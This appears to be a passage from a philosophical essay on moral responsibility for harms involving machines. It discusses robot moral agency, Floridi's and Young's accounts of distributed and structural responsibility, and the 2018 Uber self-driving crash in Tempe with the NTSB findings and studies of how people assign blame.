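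One problem is that children don't choose their upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary, then comes to doubt what he is doing and becomes a peace activist. They wonder whether we can imagine a robot doing this. But they have already supposed that the robot can reflect critically on its values. If it rejected its engineers' values, it would be more like the soldier's son than like Ann's colleague. Their argument works better against machines that can't revise the values their makers gave them.

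In a later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä consider whether a human and a machine can form a single "hybrid agent" that is responsible for what they do together. Christian Neuhäuser had suggested that they can, and that the machine would then bear part of the responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partially responsible either. This is convincing even for someone who doubts their argument about Ann, because something that can't be responsible at all can't have a share of responsibility, just as a dog can't own part of a house.

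Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, defends the idea that robots can be responsible by lowering the standard for responsibility. Gogoshin argues that we can't see people's reasons when we praise and blame them, so we respond to and encourage only good behaviour. A robot that reliably followed moral rules would meet the same standard and so be responsible. Gogoshin admits that this falls short of full moral autonomy. It is also unclear what blame would achieve if the robot did cause harm. On Gogoshin's account, blame works on people by hurting them, so a robot without feelings would have to learn in some other way.

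Brey expects that some future robots will be able to reason about right and wrong, and he thinks people already expect machines not to produce unethical results. Such robots would meet two of his three conditions for moral agency but fail the third, responsibility, because they lack free will and can't feel pleasure or pain. He proposes calling them "quasi-moral agents". A robot that could explain its moral reasoning and accept criticism might have something resembling responsibility, but he doubts that it would be actual responsibility. He regards nearly all other machines, including most intelligent ones, as only moral factors.

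Brey's account seems the best of these for present purposes. It lets us say that the navigation program contributed more to the blocked lane than any driver did, and that someone must correct it, without suggesting that the company is less responsible. It also allows a machine to reduce someone's responsibility without becoming responsible itself. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues argue in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* that AI which extends a person's thinking can also undermine her autonomy and so make her less responsible. A driver who has followed the app for years may hardly consider other routes any more. That could partly excuse her, but it doesn't follow that the app has taken on the responsibility she has lost.

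### Causes and reasons

*Resultant moral luck and the scope of moral responsibility* makes the general point that causation alone doesn't distinguish accidents from bad deeds, although the two leave people with different obligations. If causing a harm is enough to make someone responsible for it, a driver who innocently followed an app's directions is as responsible as one who blocked the lane out of spite.

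Floridi can deal with the spiteful driver because his rule is for acts that are harmless in themselves and leaves ordinary individual responsibility in place, so she also answers for her spite. The people whose CVs Amazon's program may have learned from are a harder case. They helped to cause the discrimination, so denying involvement isn't enough to excuse them. But they only applied for a job, and they could neither have foreseen nor prevented what the program did. To excuse them, Floridi needs the version of his rule that makes responsibility depend on whether people could have avoided the harm.

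In that version, causation only supplies a list of candidates and leaves open who should answer for what. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* suggests separating the ways we hold people responsible. When an autonomous weapon breaks the rules of war, its designer might have to compensate the victims, the commander's career might suffer, and criminal charges might be appropriate only for someone else. In the blocked lane case, the company could compensate the family and its engineers could change the program, while the drivers face no penalty. This seems fairer than holding everyone fully responsible, but it requires a judgement about each of them, which Floridi's default was meant to avoid.

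### Responsibility without fault

Floridi concedes that it may be unfair to hold people responsible for something they neither intended nor could have avoided. Sometimes, he says, the unfairness is simply tragic. He cites the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who thought that people are responsible for the results of what they do, even when the results are due to bad luck. In other cases, Floridi says, the rule is common knowledge beforehand, as it is among Dutch cyclists, and this makes up for some of the unfairness.

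The appeal to tragedy is plausible for Kiener's lorry driver, who is answerable but not to blame. But responsibility in Floridi's sense includes being open to blame. Common knowledge is also useful only to people who can act on it. Floridi acknowledges that a successful executive can oppose a boss's immoral plan, or resign over it, more easily than a young employee can. The home carer with the lifting robot already knew that it jolted. Telling her that she would be fully responsible for any injury would have frightened her without giving her any way to prevent one.

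The rule is easier to defend as forward-looking. Floridi says its purpose is to prevent harm, not to punish people for past harm. If being responsible for the blocked lane mainly means having to help prevent the next one, telling a blameless driver that she is responsible does not insult her. The family might feel that this leaves out something they are owed, but they could still demand an account from anyone who should have acted differently.

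People can also accept responsibility voluntarily. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* takes this idea from the philosopher John Danaher, who applied it to tragic choices, and extends it to cases such as a radiologist who defers to an opaque tool. If the people who use and supply the tool agree beforehand to share responsibility for its mistakes, none of them can complain that it came as a surprise. But the arrangement is voluntary, and a company that expects expensive mistakes has the least reason to join.

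### When everyone is responsible

Another worry is that people won't feel responsible for something if everyone is responsible for it. Floridi shares this worry, and complains that "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility". He therefore doesn't divide responsibility into shares, and holds each of the 300 drivers responsible for the whole delay. He thinks that the more people are responsible, the more likely it is that one of them will urge caution. He adds that we already do something similar, but more crudely, when we blame a general or a company director for mistakes they knew nothing about.

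Whether this works probably depends on the size of the network. Three cyclists can see one another, and two of them can tell the third to drop back. The 300 drivers are strangers who may not know that the app has sent the others the same way. Even if they knew, Floridi expects that cautious people would do more than their share and reckless people would rely on them, as happens on motorways. Others might withdraw altogether, just as nobody would graze a cow on common land if doing so once made them fully responsible for ruining it. He suggests incentives to take reasonable risks, which he compares to liability insurance. But well-insured people have less reason to be careful, so these incentives could weaken the pressure the rule is supposed to create.

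A smaller demand may be more effective. *Taxing Meat* discusses antibiotic resistance, to which each person's contribution is too small to notice. It proposes that people are responsible for contributing, not for the effect of their contribution, and that each owes a fair share of the effort to prevent the harm. A driver's fair share might be to accept ten more minutes on the main road when the app warns her that the lane is filling up, which is a demand she can meet and know she has met.

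This assumes that the drivers have a collective obligation to keep the lane clear. *Taxing Meat* concerns a collective that is already responsible for the harm, and 300 strangers may not be such a collective. According to *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?*, a random collection of people has no responsibility beyond that of its individual members. *Responsibility Voids and Cooperation* argues that when people reasonably act as individuals, the result may be a tragedy, but it leaves no collective blame that the individuals escape. This seems right about the drivers if they had no warning.

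That verdict isn't right for the company, because its staff can make decisions together, it has data on all 300 cars, and it can limit how many the app sends down the lane. Analyzing the whole network is valuable here because it shows how much more the company could do than anyone else, which an investigator who interviewed only the drivers would miss.

The home carers' pay is different, because nobody was in the company's position while the rate fell behind costs. Floridi's default would make every councillor of the past twenty years fully responsible for the client's broken hip, including those who have left office. Only the present council can raise the rate, even if its members had no part in letting it fall behind.

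## Responsibility for harmful arrangements when no one is at fault

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that people in the present councillors' position are responsible for changing an unjust arrangement even if none of them is to blame for it. Unlike Floridi, she separated responsibility for correcting an injustice from blame for causing it.

### Sandy's search for a flat

Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, describes Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. A developer buys the run-down city building where she rents and plans to turn it into flats for sale. Sandy already spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for somewhere closer to work. The few flats near the mall are too expensive, and most of those she can afford are on the other side of the city, so she uses her savings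 as a down payment on a car. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from the mall, planning to sleep in the living room. Then she learns that the deposit is three months' rent. She no longer has the money, the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years, and she may become homeless.

Nobody in the story wrongs Sandy. The landlord was entitled to sell, the developer was responding to young professionals who wanted to live in the city, and a letting agent went out of his way to help her. But Young calls Sandy's situation a structural injustice rather than bad luck, because anyone could have predicted that a housing market like this would leave some people without a decent home. In a structural injustice, social processes together put large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while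 giving other people more power or opportunity.

A structure, as Young uses the word, exists only in what people do. It includes the positions they occupy, the rules and habits they follow, and the physical results of earlier decisions, such as where planners put the motorways. People often maintain a structure by acting sensibly within it. For example, families move to the suburbs because they expect better schools and safer streets. Their money improves the suburbs, the city neighbourhoods they left decline, and the rents near Sandy's mall go up.

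Predictable harm isn't always unjust. Browne and McKeown (2024) report in *What Is Structural Injustice?* that the philosopher Jonathan Wolff distinguishes structural injustice from structural harm, which is merely an unfortunate result of how a society works. He thinks we need an identifiable reason to call a harm an injustice. If a scan-reading tool missed a few tumours in rich and poor patients alike, and every alternative missed more, the misses might be a structural harm but not an injustice.

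### Liability and social connection

Young contrasts two ways of assigning responsibility. Under the "liability model", we look for people whose actions caused a harm, check that they acted voluntarily and knew enough, and then blame them or make them pay. She includes strict liability because it also applies to a past harm and singles out someone to answer for it. She thinks we need this model. A landlord who turned Sandy away because of her race, for instance, would deserve blame. But someone who knew only this model would conclude that Sandy had suffered a misfortune, since no one is at fault in her actual case.

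Young's alternative is the "social connection model", on which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process has a responsibility to help change it. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), Young applies it to clothing factories where people work up to sixteen hours a day. The American retailer J.C. Penney dealt with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. A factory manager who hires thugs to beat workers is guilty of a crime, but managers who merely pay badly can often say, with some justification, that a competitor would undercut them if they paid more. Shoppers have done nothing to any particular worker, but they help keep the system going.

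The two models differ in several ways. Punishing the manager who hired the thugs usually clears the other suspects of the beatings, but it doesn't relieve retailers and shoppers of their responsibility for the conditions in the factories. Blame also presupposes that someone has departed from a normal state of affairs, while Young questions whether what is normal is acceptable. Her model is mainly forward-looking, so she examines the past to learn how the process works, not to find a culprit. Each person bears the responsibility personally, although nobody can isolate what each contributed. People can fulfil it only by acting together, because a single shopper who boycotts a brand won't change conditions in its factories.

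Young thinks victims share this responsibility too. Factory workers have the strongest interest in change and know the factories best, but where they aren't free to organise, they need support from safer, richer people. Giving workers a share of the responsibility doesn't excuse anyone else, as blaming them would.

### From housing to machines

In *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance* (2025), the Cambridge political theorist Jude Browne applies the idea of structural injustice to AI, distinguishing harms for which someone is liable from structural ones. She has also suggested that being untraceable could be a defining feature of structural injustice, and that a structural injustice can become one that is someone's fault, or the reverse. Suppose many employers use hiring programs that tend to reject people who have taken time off to care for relatives. At first, it may be impossible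 to trace this pattern to any particular decision. But if an audit finds that one program is rejecting carers, an employer who keeps using it is at fault.

It matters why a harm can't be traced to a culprit. Sandy's homelessness would have no culprit even if we knew everything about everyone's choices. But when an opaque program fails, one careless company may have caused the harm and left too little evidence to prove it. If we called every unexplained machine failure a structural injustice, we would reward companies for keeping poor records.

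Kuilman proposes a simpler way to assign responsibility when the causes of a harm are unclear. On this view, some harms come from the whole socio-technical system that grows up around a machine, and those who have accumulated the most power, influence and privilege from that system are responsible for it. This is more selective than Young's model, which gives everyone who takes part some responsibility, and investigators don't have to trace each cause. However, power and gain don't always go together, and it isn't obvious how to compare, for example, a regulator who has great power over a machine but doesn't profit from it with a shareholder who profits but has little say.

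In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) argues that people should examine both the norms for AI and whether anyone is breaking them. She combines Young's model with an idea from the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel. He held that people who can discuss problems with one another share a responsibility to discover them and to make sure that someone is assigned to solve them. For example, the EU's AI Act is meant to protect fundamental rights and to promote innovation, and Buddeberg thinks citizens should keep discussing how to weigh these aims.

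Buddeberg welcomes the norm that a "human in the loop" should check a machine's decisions, but doubts that organisations can always find someone able to do the job, especially when the machine is opaque. She also asks whether doctors who use AI diagnoses will continue to trust their own judgement, and whether they might eventually lose that judgement. Each doctor who accepts a machine's diagnosis does little to weaken the profession's judgement, so it would be hard to blame anyone for such a loss.

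Buddeberg sees a parallel between the AI industry and the factories Young describes. Drawing on *Feeding the Machine*, a 2024 study by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, she describes people in East Africa and South-East Asia who label training data on short contracts, for very long hours and sometimes for less than they need to live on. Very few users know how much of this work goes into an AI system, so taking responsibility for working conditions is harder for them than for people who buy cheap clothes.

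### Four grounds for dividing the work

Critics could object that Young makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. She replies that people can't work on every injustice they are connected to, and should consider their own position when deciding what to do. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), published after her death, she suggests that they consider their power over the process, the privileges they get from it, their interest in changing it, and their collective ability, meaning their access to existing organisations. In *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, Gunnemyr explains that people are responsible because they take part in the process, and that these four considerations only help them decide what to do.

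In *Structural Responsibility*, Marin (2024) recounts Young's example of collective ability. In the late 1990s, American students who opposed sweatshops focused on their own universities, which had more influence over the clothing trade than individual shoppers did. The students could use the universities' existing organisation to spread the word, and some universities came to support groups that promoted workers' rights.

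The quota hospital, where radiologists have two minutes to check each scan, shows how the grounds work. Suppose the quota exists because the health ministry pays every hospital the same low fee per scan, not because one manager chose it. Hospitals in rich districts can add their own money, but those in poor districts can't, so their radiologists have to work faster. Out of every 1,000 patients with tumours, the tool misses 40. Radiologists in rich districts have time to catch 20 of these, but those in poor districts catch only 4, so 20 patients go home undiagnosed in rich districts and 36 in poor ones. Everyone has followed the rules, including the maker, which disclosed the error rate, and the regulator, which approved the tool because a radiologist signs every result.

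The regulator has more power than the hospital, the maker or the patients. It could require a minimum reading time in every hospital, so that none could undercut the others by rushing. Young similarly argues that labour laws protect decent employers from less scrupulous ones. The maker also has some power, since it could design the tool to set aside doubtful scans for a longer check. The hospital could slow down on its own, but would then have to turn patients away.

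Judged by privilege, responsibility falls mainly on the maker, which earns money from every scan. Young thinks people who benefit from an injustice should do more to correct it because they can adapt without serious hardship. A profitable maker could pay for independent checks on how well the tool and the radiologists work together. The hospital, which is barely solvent, gains much less from the arrangement.

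The patients have the greatest interest in change. They may also know things that the others don't, such as how often a family doctor dismissed their symptoms because the scan was "clear". But a patient whose tumour the tool missed feels reassured and may not discover the mistake for a year, whereas Sandy knew at once that she had nowhere to live. Patients can hardly campaign against a danger they haven't heard of, so the hospital and the tool's maker should first count the missed tumours and publish the figures.

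Collective ability matters most for the radiologists and patients, who have little power individually. If one radiologist refuses to sign, the hospital can replace her. Her professional association could limit the number of scans per shift for all its members, and a cancer charity could pressure the ministry to raise the fee.

The grounds can conflict. Young observes that the people with the most power over an unjust process often have the greatest interest in keeping it. The maker, for example, is unlikely to campaign for hospitals to slow down if it would then sell fewer licences. Young therefore gives people with less power the task of pressuring those with more.

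### Blame for neglecting the task

Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's last book, accepts much of the theory but objects to separating forward-looking responsibility from blame. She argues that if people have a task and neglect it, we can eventually blame them for having neglected it.

Young had a practical reason for avoiding blame, which was that she thought people who feel accused look for excuses, or for someone else to accuse, when they need to work together. This is good advice for running a campaign, but it doesn't show that nobody is ever to blame. If the regulator receives the figures on missed tumours and ignores them for three years, it is at fault for letting the arrangement continue, even if it wasn't at fault when the arrangement began.

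It is less clear who else would be to blame. According to Marin, Catherine Lu thinks everyone who contributes to an injustice and neglects their responsibility for it is blameworthy. Alasia Nuti reserves moral blame for powerful agents such as states, because an ordinary person's contribution makes almost no difference. Nuti's view seems fairer to the hospital's patients, some of whom are too ill to campaign. But it could let ordinary people off too easily when they act together. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* criticizes Young's own model for the same reason, arguing that it plays down the American people's culpability for continuing the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush.

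Maeve McKeown's classification of structural injustices helps to show when blame is appropriate. In a "pure" case, nobody intended or could have foreseen the injustice, and nobody can remedy it. In an "avoidable" case, powerful agents could foresee and remedy it but don't. In a "deliberate" case, they maintain it because they benefit. The quota hospital becomes an avoidable case once the ministry and the regulator have the figures. Cases where nobody is at fault may therefore be less common than Young's examples suggest, and may not last long.

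### What one person has to do

Erck, in *Taking responsibility responsibly*, asks what Young's account of responsibility calls on individuals to do. Young deliberately leaves people a lot of discretion. Gunnemyr compares this to a parent's responsibility to see that her children learn to swim, where it is largely up to her how and when they learn. But unlike a parent, who can tell whether her child can swim, a radiologist who has written two letters and attended a meeting can't easily tell whether she has done enough.

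Marin thinks Young is wrong to focus mostly on what people can do as citizens, such as persuading others and joining campaigns, which they could do from almost any position in society. People also have powers that come from their particular positions, which give them access to certain resources and affect how others interpret what they do. The anti-sweatshop students were influential partly because people regarded college students as respectable and knowledgeable.

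Marin's main example is the "wages for housework" campaign of the 1970s. By demanding pay, women treated housework as work rather than as something they should do out of love. According to Marin, the demand could challenge that expectation only because it came from the people expected to do the work for free. She contrasts the campaign with Robin Zheng's view that people should push the boundaries of their social roles, as when a professor asks a dean to adopt gender-neutral language. Marin thinks such requests may add to what people expect of professors without changing the wider structure.

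Marin's approach would give the radiologists something more definite to do. They could all write "not independently checked" beside their signatures whenever they hadn't had time to read a scan properly. The regulator approved the tool on the assumption that a signature meant a real check, and only the people who sign can show that it doesn't. But Marin acknowledges that the success of such actions depends on how the public interprets them. Patients might see the note as a warning about the quota, or as an excuse for careless work. A radiologist who wrote it alone could also lose her job, so it would be unreasonable to demand this of her before others had agreed to join.

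Gunnemyr objects that Young may be assigning responsibility to the wrong people. On her model, only participants in an unjust process are responsible for changing it. But a bystander can be responsible for saving a drowning child, and a university laboratory with no connection to the hospital might be the only group able to test the tool independently. Conversely, some participants have an excuse or more urgent obligations. Gunnemyr suggests that participation seems important because most participants also cause the injustice to continue, benefit from it, have ties to the victims or are able to help. If he is right, both the radiologists and the laboratory should act mainly because they are able to.

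### What the victims are owed

On Young's account, people are responsible for changing the process, but Gunnemyr points out that this doesn't include compensating the victims. Young sees no point in demanding compensation from everyone who contributed, in proportion to what they did, because nobody can work out the proportions. But reforming the city's housing market within ten years won't give Sandy anywhere to sleep tonight. Wolff likewise warns that people who concentrate on large-scale change can overlook individual victims.

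Young's argument shows only that we can't divide the bill according to what each person did. We could still divide it another way, such as by ability to pay. Young notes that on some theories of justice, including Ronald Dworkin's, society as a whole should compensate people for hardships they didn't choose. Without deciding who was to blame, the ministry could add a small charge to every scan to pay for treating patients whose tumours were missed. Money wouldn't give those patients the explanation that Kiener and Coeckelbergh think they are owed, but the patients could at least learn from the published figures how the quota had affected their chances.

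### Watching over the system

In a conference talk, Russell (2026) revises Young's theory so that it allows for blame. Russell describes political responsibility as a set of "duties of superintendence", which require people and institutions to monitor, evaluate and manage social systems so that they work justly. These are second-order duties because they concern how well other duties and rules work together. For example, the radiologist has a duty to read each scan, and someone else has a duty to find out whether radiologists who read at that pace still catch tumours. Citizens have some of these second-order duties, but states and other powerful institutions have the most. If they neglect these duties, the victims can have a justified grievance, and blame may be appropriate even though nobody culpably caused the harm.

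Even if none of the councillors could have foreseen the client's broken hip, someone on the council should have compared the carers' rate of pay with what care actually cost at some point in those twenty years. If nobody did, the council is more open to criticism than any individual member, especially a member who served for only a year or two and had no reason to think the figures were out of date.

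Superintendence also suits learning machines, because people can monitor a machine even when they can't predict what it will do. A regulator that approved the scan-reading tool on the assumption that radiologists would check it, and then never asked how long they had for each scan, has neglected its duty even if its original decision was sound. But citizens can't monitor a tool whose results the maker keeps secret, so the duty falls first on institutions that can demand those results. Monitoring is even harder when nobody has agreed how to measure a change, such as the gradual loss of doctors' own judgement that worries Buddeberg.

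## The 2018 Tempe crash judged by both approaches

In early 2018 Arizona let companies test self-driving cars on public roads without asking how they would keep the people supervising the cars alert. On the evening of 18 March, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, doesn't assign blame, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. But the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains most of the facts needed to apply either approach.

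### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, sat alone in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the software, keep her hands near the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. The car was travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road.

| Seconds before impact | What the software made of Herzberg | Other events |
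|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, not moving | |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, not moving | |
| 3.9 | A vehicle driving along the next lane | The car comes out of a bend |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between a vehicle and an unknown object | |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not moving | |
| 2.5 | A bicycle riding along the next lane | |
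| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | The software detects an emergency but holds back from braking |
| About 1 | | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | | An alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed its label for her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object and couldn't predict her path into the car's lane.

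Uber had programmed the software to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no warning during that second. The software would then brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show that she hadn't. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

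### What Uber and Arizona had decided

The Volvo came with its own system for detecting pedestrians and braking automatically. Uber switched this off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

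Uber used to put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but Uber rarely checked the recordings. In the year before the crash, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving and had received a reward for her performance. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked the recordings of her.

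Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Arizona didn't require companies to apply for permission to test a car with someone inside. The federal agency responsible for vehicle safety invited companies to submit reports on their safety plans, but didn't require the reports or evaluate them.

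The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk. It thought methamphetamine had possibly impaired her judgement.

Uber quickly reached a settlement with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Vasquez's case took more than five years. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, as Shepardson reported in *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

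### Who could have prevented the crash

Under the context-dependent approach, Vasquez meets both conditions for responsibility. She could have braked or steered at any time. She also knew she had to watch the road, because Uber banned phones and trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks. When she looked up, she had about a second left, but like a drunk driver, she had lost control through an earlier choice.

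Vasquez has a partial excuse, because people monitoring a machine pay less attention the more reliable it is. The NTSB calls this "automation complacency" and considers her long distraction a typical effect of it. She would be easier to excuse if her mind had wandered after 73 trips, but she was streaming a television show, which she began before the car reached a public road.

Uber's managers also meet both conditions. They chose to use unfinished software in traffic, so they have to answer for taking that risk. They knew some operators used phones, since they had caught 18 of them, and they had cameras to check on the rest. They could also have kept Volvo's braking system on. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority. Nine months after the crash, it was testing again with both systems on.

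Uber also can't use Matthias's excuse that a learning machine did something its makers couldn't predict. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of labels the software gave Herzberg, but its designers had decided how it would respond when a label changed. Uber's operators also told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

Chockler and Halpern's measure gives a rough idea of how much each decision mattered. If an attentive operator would have prevented the collision, Vasquez's distraction has a degree of responsibility of 1. If Volvo's 20 variations are equally likely, Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's braking system has an expected degree of at least 17/20, or 0.85, which doesn't reduce Vasquez's.

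Herzberg took a risk by crossing where she did. However, Arizona law requires drivers to take care to avoid any pedestrian on any road, and she had no say in whether Uber tested its software there. On this approach, then, Vasquez is to blame for not watching the road, and Uber's managers for relying so heavily on her to do so.

### Why one distraction was enough

A structuralist would ask how one person's distraction could be enough to kill someone. The NTSB argues that a company testing unfinished software needs several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can prevent an accident. Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic braking, removed the second operator, and delayed its own software's emergency braking. It had a reason for each decision, but each gave the remaining operator more to do or left less protection against her mistakes. Uber also had no safety department, which made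 it harder for the company to notice how much now depended on her.

Uber bears the largest share of responsibility on this approach, because it had the most power over the arrangement and the most to gain from it. Arizona and the federal government also have a share. The federal government traditionally regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. A test car driven partly by software doesn't fit this division well, so each could leave regulating it to the other.

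The city also had a small part in the arrangement. Beside the place where Herzberg crossed, the median had decorative brickwork that looked like a path, although signs directed pedestrians to use the crosswalk. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that were hard to walk on.

The crash differs from Young's example of Sandy's search for a flat, where nobody was at fault, because we can trace the crash to particular decisions. Uber is therefore at fault under both approaches. But a structuralist would also be concerned about what happened afterwards. Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, yet when the NTSB published its findings 20 months later, other companies could still test cars there the way Uber had.

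### Changing one fact

If Vasquez had been watching the road, she would probably have prevented the crash, and neither she nor Uber would have been responsible for a death. A structuralist would still object to Uber's arrangements, because the car would have been just as dangerous with the next operator who looked away. If Vasquez had been watching but Herzberg had come into view only a second before impact, the context-dependent verdict would change more. Vasquez would have an excuse, and most of the blame would fall on the managers who had relied on human reactions to prevent such a crash.

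A second person in the car might change both verdicts. The second operator's laptop could have distracted them too, but the NTSB thought their presence would have reminded the driver of her responsibilities. Few people would stream a television show next to a colleague at work. If Vasquez had done it anyway, a colleague who noticed and said nothing would share the blame, and Uber would bear less of it. A structuralist would consider having two operators safer but would still criticise Uber for switching off Volvo's braking system.

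After the crash, Pennsylvania began asking companies that test at more than 25 mph to provide either a second operator or extra training. If Arizona had already required a second operator and Uber had ignored the rule, both approaches would blame Uber more, and a structuralist would hold Arizona less responsible, provided that it had tried to enforce the rule. Vasquez would be no less to blame for watching her phone.

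Stricter rules can also encourage companies to take risks. California makes companies report how often their software stops driving or a person takes over. Critics have pointed out that a company could improve its figures by letting the software keep driving in more dangerous conditions.

### The moral crumple zone

Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but didn't rule out charges against Vasquez. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) warns that people often blame the nearest human when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with limited control over a system absorbs the blame, which protects the system.

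One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots made mistakes they could easily have corrected. American news reports focused on these mistakes, although the manufacturer already knew about the problem with the sensors and had begun replacing them on planes of this model.

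Certification rules encouraged this view of the accident. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilots a specified amount of time to take over. Under these rules, if the handover itself confuses the pilots, only they can be said to have failed.

Operators don't always get the blame. After the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that investigators had studied the overdoses for months before the public heard about them, and that the operators couldn't tell that the machine was malfunctioning.

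Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. She had more opportunity to prevent the accident than the Therac-25 operators did, and she chose to watch her phone. But blaming her alone would also hold her responsible for decisions about braking and staffing that she did not make.

Elish's idea doesn't refute the context-dependent approach. Blame can fall on the wrong person only if someone else deserves it more, and Elish judges this largely by how much control each person had, which is the control condition. Someone who blames the operator without asking who designed her job applies the context-dependent approach carelessly.

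A critic could reply that people will usually apply it carelessly. Within days of the crash, the public saw video of Vasquez looking down, but the NTSB's full account of Uber's decisions took 20 months to appear. A company can also design an operator's job so that she appears to be in control, with a brake pedal, three weeks of training and a rule against phones, and then almost any crash will look like her fault.

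The best answer is to ask what an operator can reasonably keep doing for a whole shift, as well as what she could have done in the last few seconds. Porter and colleagues' test of whether a task is achievable requires both questions. But an investigator who begins with the operator may never ask about the whole shift, which is a good practical reason to begin with the arrangement.

### How people share out blame

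Experiments suggest that people blame humans more readily than machines in some cases, even when both made a mistake. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people about imaginary cars with a main driver and a second driver who could step in. Either driver could be human or machine. In their first study, 786 Americans recruited online rated how much each driver was to blame for a pedestrian's death and how much each had caused it. The two ratings were similar, so the researchers combined them.

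In one story, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. The average ratings, out of 100, were:

| Main driver | Second driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

The car with a machine as the main driver and a human as the second driver resembles the one in Tempe. People blamed the machine less when it shared the driving with a human than with another machine, even though it did the same thing in both cases. They didn't blame humans less when they shared the driving with a machine.

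In another story, the main driver was driving safely until the second driver wrongly took over and hit the pedestrian. The second driver's rating was 84 if it was a machine and 87 if it was a human, which is not a significant difference, so participants weren't generally reluctant to blame machines. They also didn't think the machines were less competent.

A second study, with 779 people, also found that machines got less blame when they shared control with a human. A third, with 973 people, described cars that had to hit either one pedestrian or five, and found no significant difference between humans and machines. The pattern may therefore be limited to cases where both drivers clearly made a mistake.

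IO+'s *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid* describes a Delft University of Technology study in which people put most of the blame on the driver even when the driver couldn't reasonably have avoided the crash.

These studies help predict how the public or a jury might react. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with car makers, who will then have less reason to improve their cars. They suggest that federal safety rules may be necessary. However, real jurors hear evidence and arguments for days, while the participants read short stories that made clear who had done what.

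We can't determine from the studies who is actually responsible. In the second study, participants gave the passenger in a fully automated car an average rating of 30 when the car swerved into a pedestrian, even though she had no part in the driving. They may have thought she accepted some responsibility by getting into the car. Whether that is a good reason depends on what she knew about the car and what other ways she had to travel, and we can't settle that by averaging people's ratings.

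The lower ratings for machines that share control with humans are also hard to justify. If Kiener is right that one person's responsibility needn't reduce another's, a human's mistake is no reason to expect less of the car's maker. Doubt that a machine can deserve blame at all wouldn't explain the lower ratings, because participants with that doubt should also have blamed the machine less when it alone had made a mistake.

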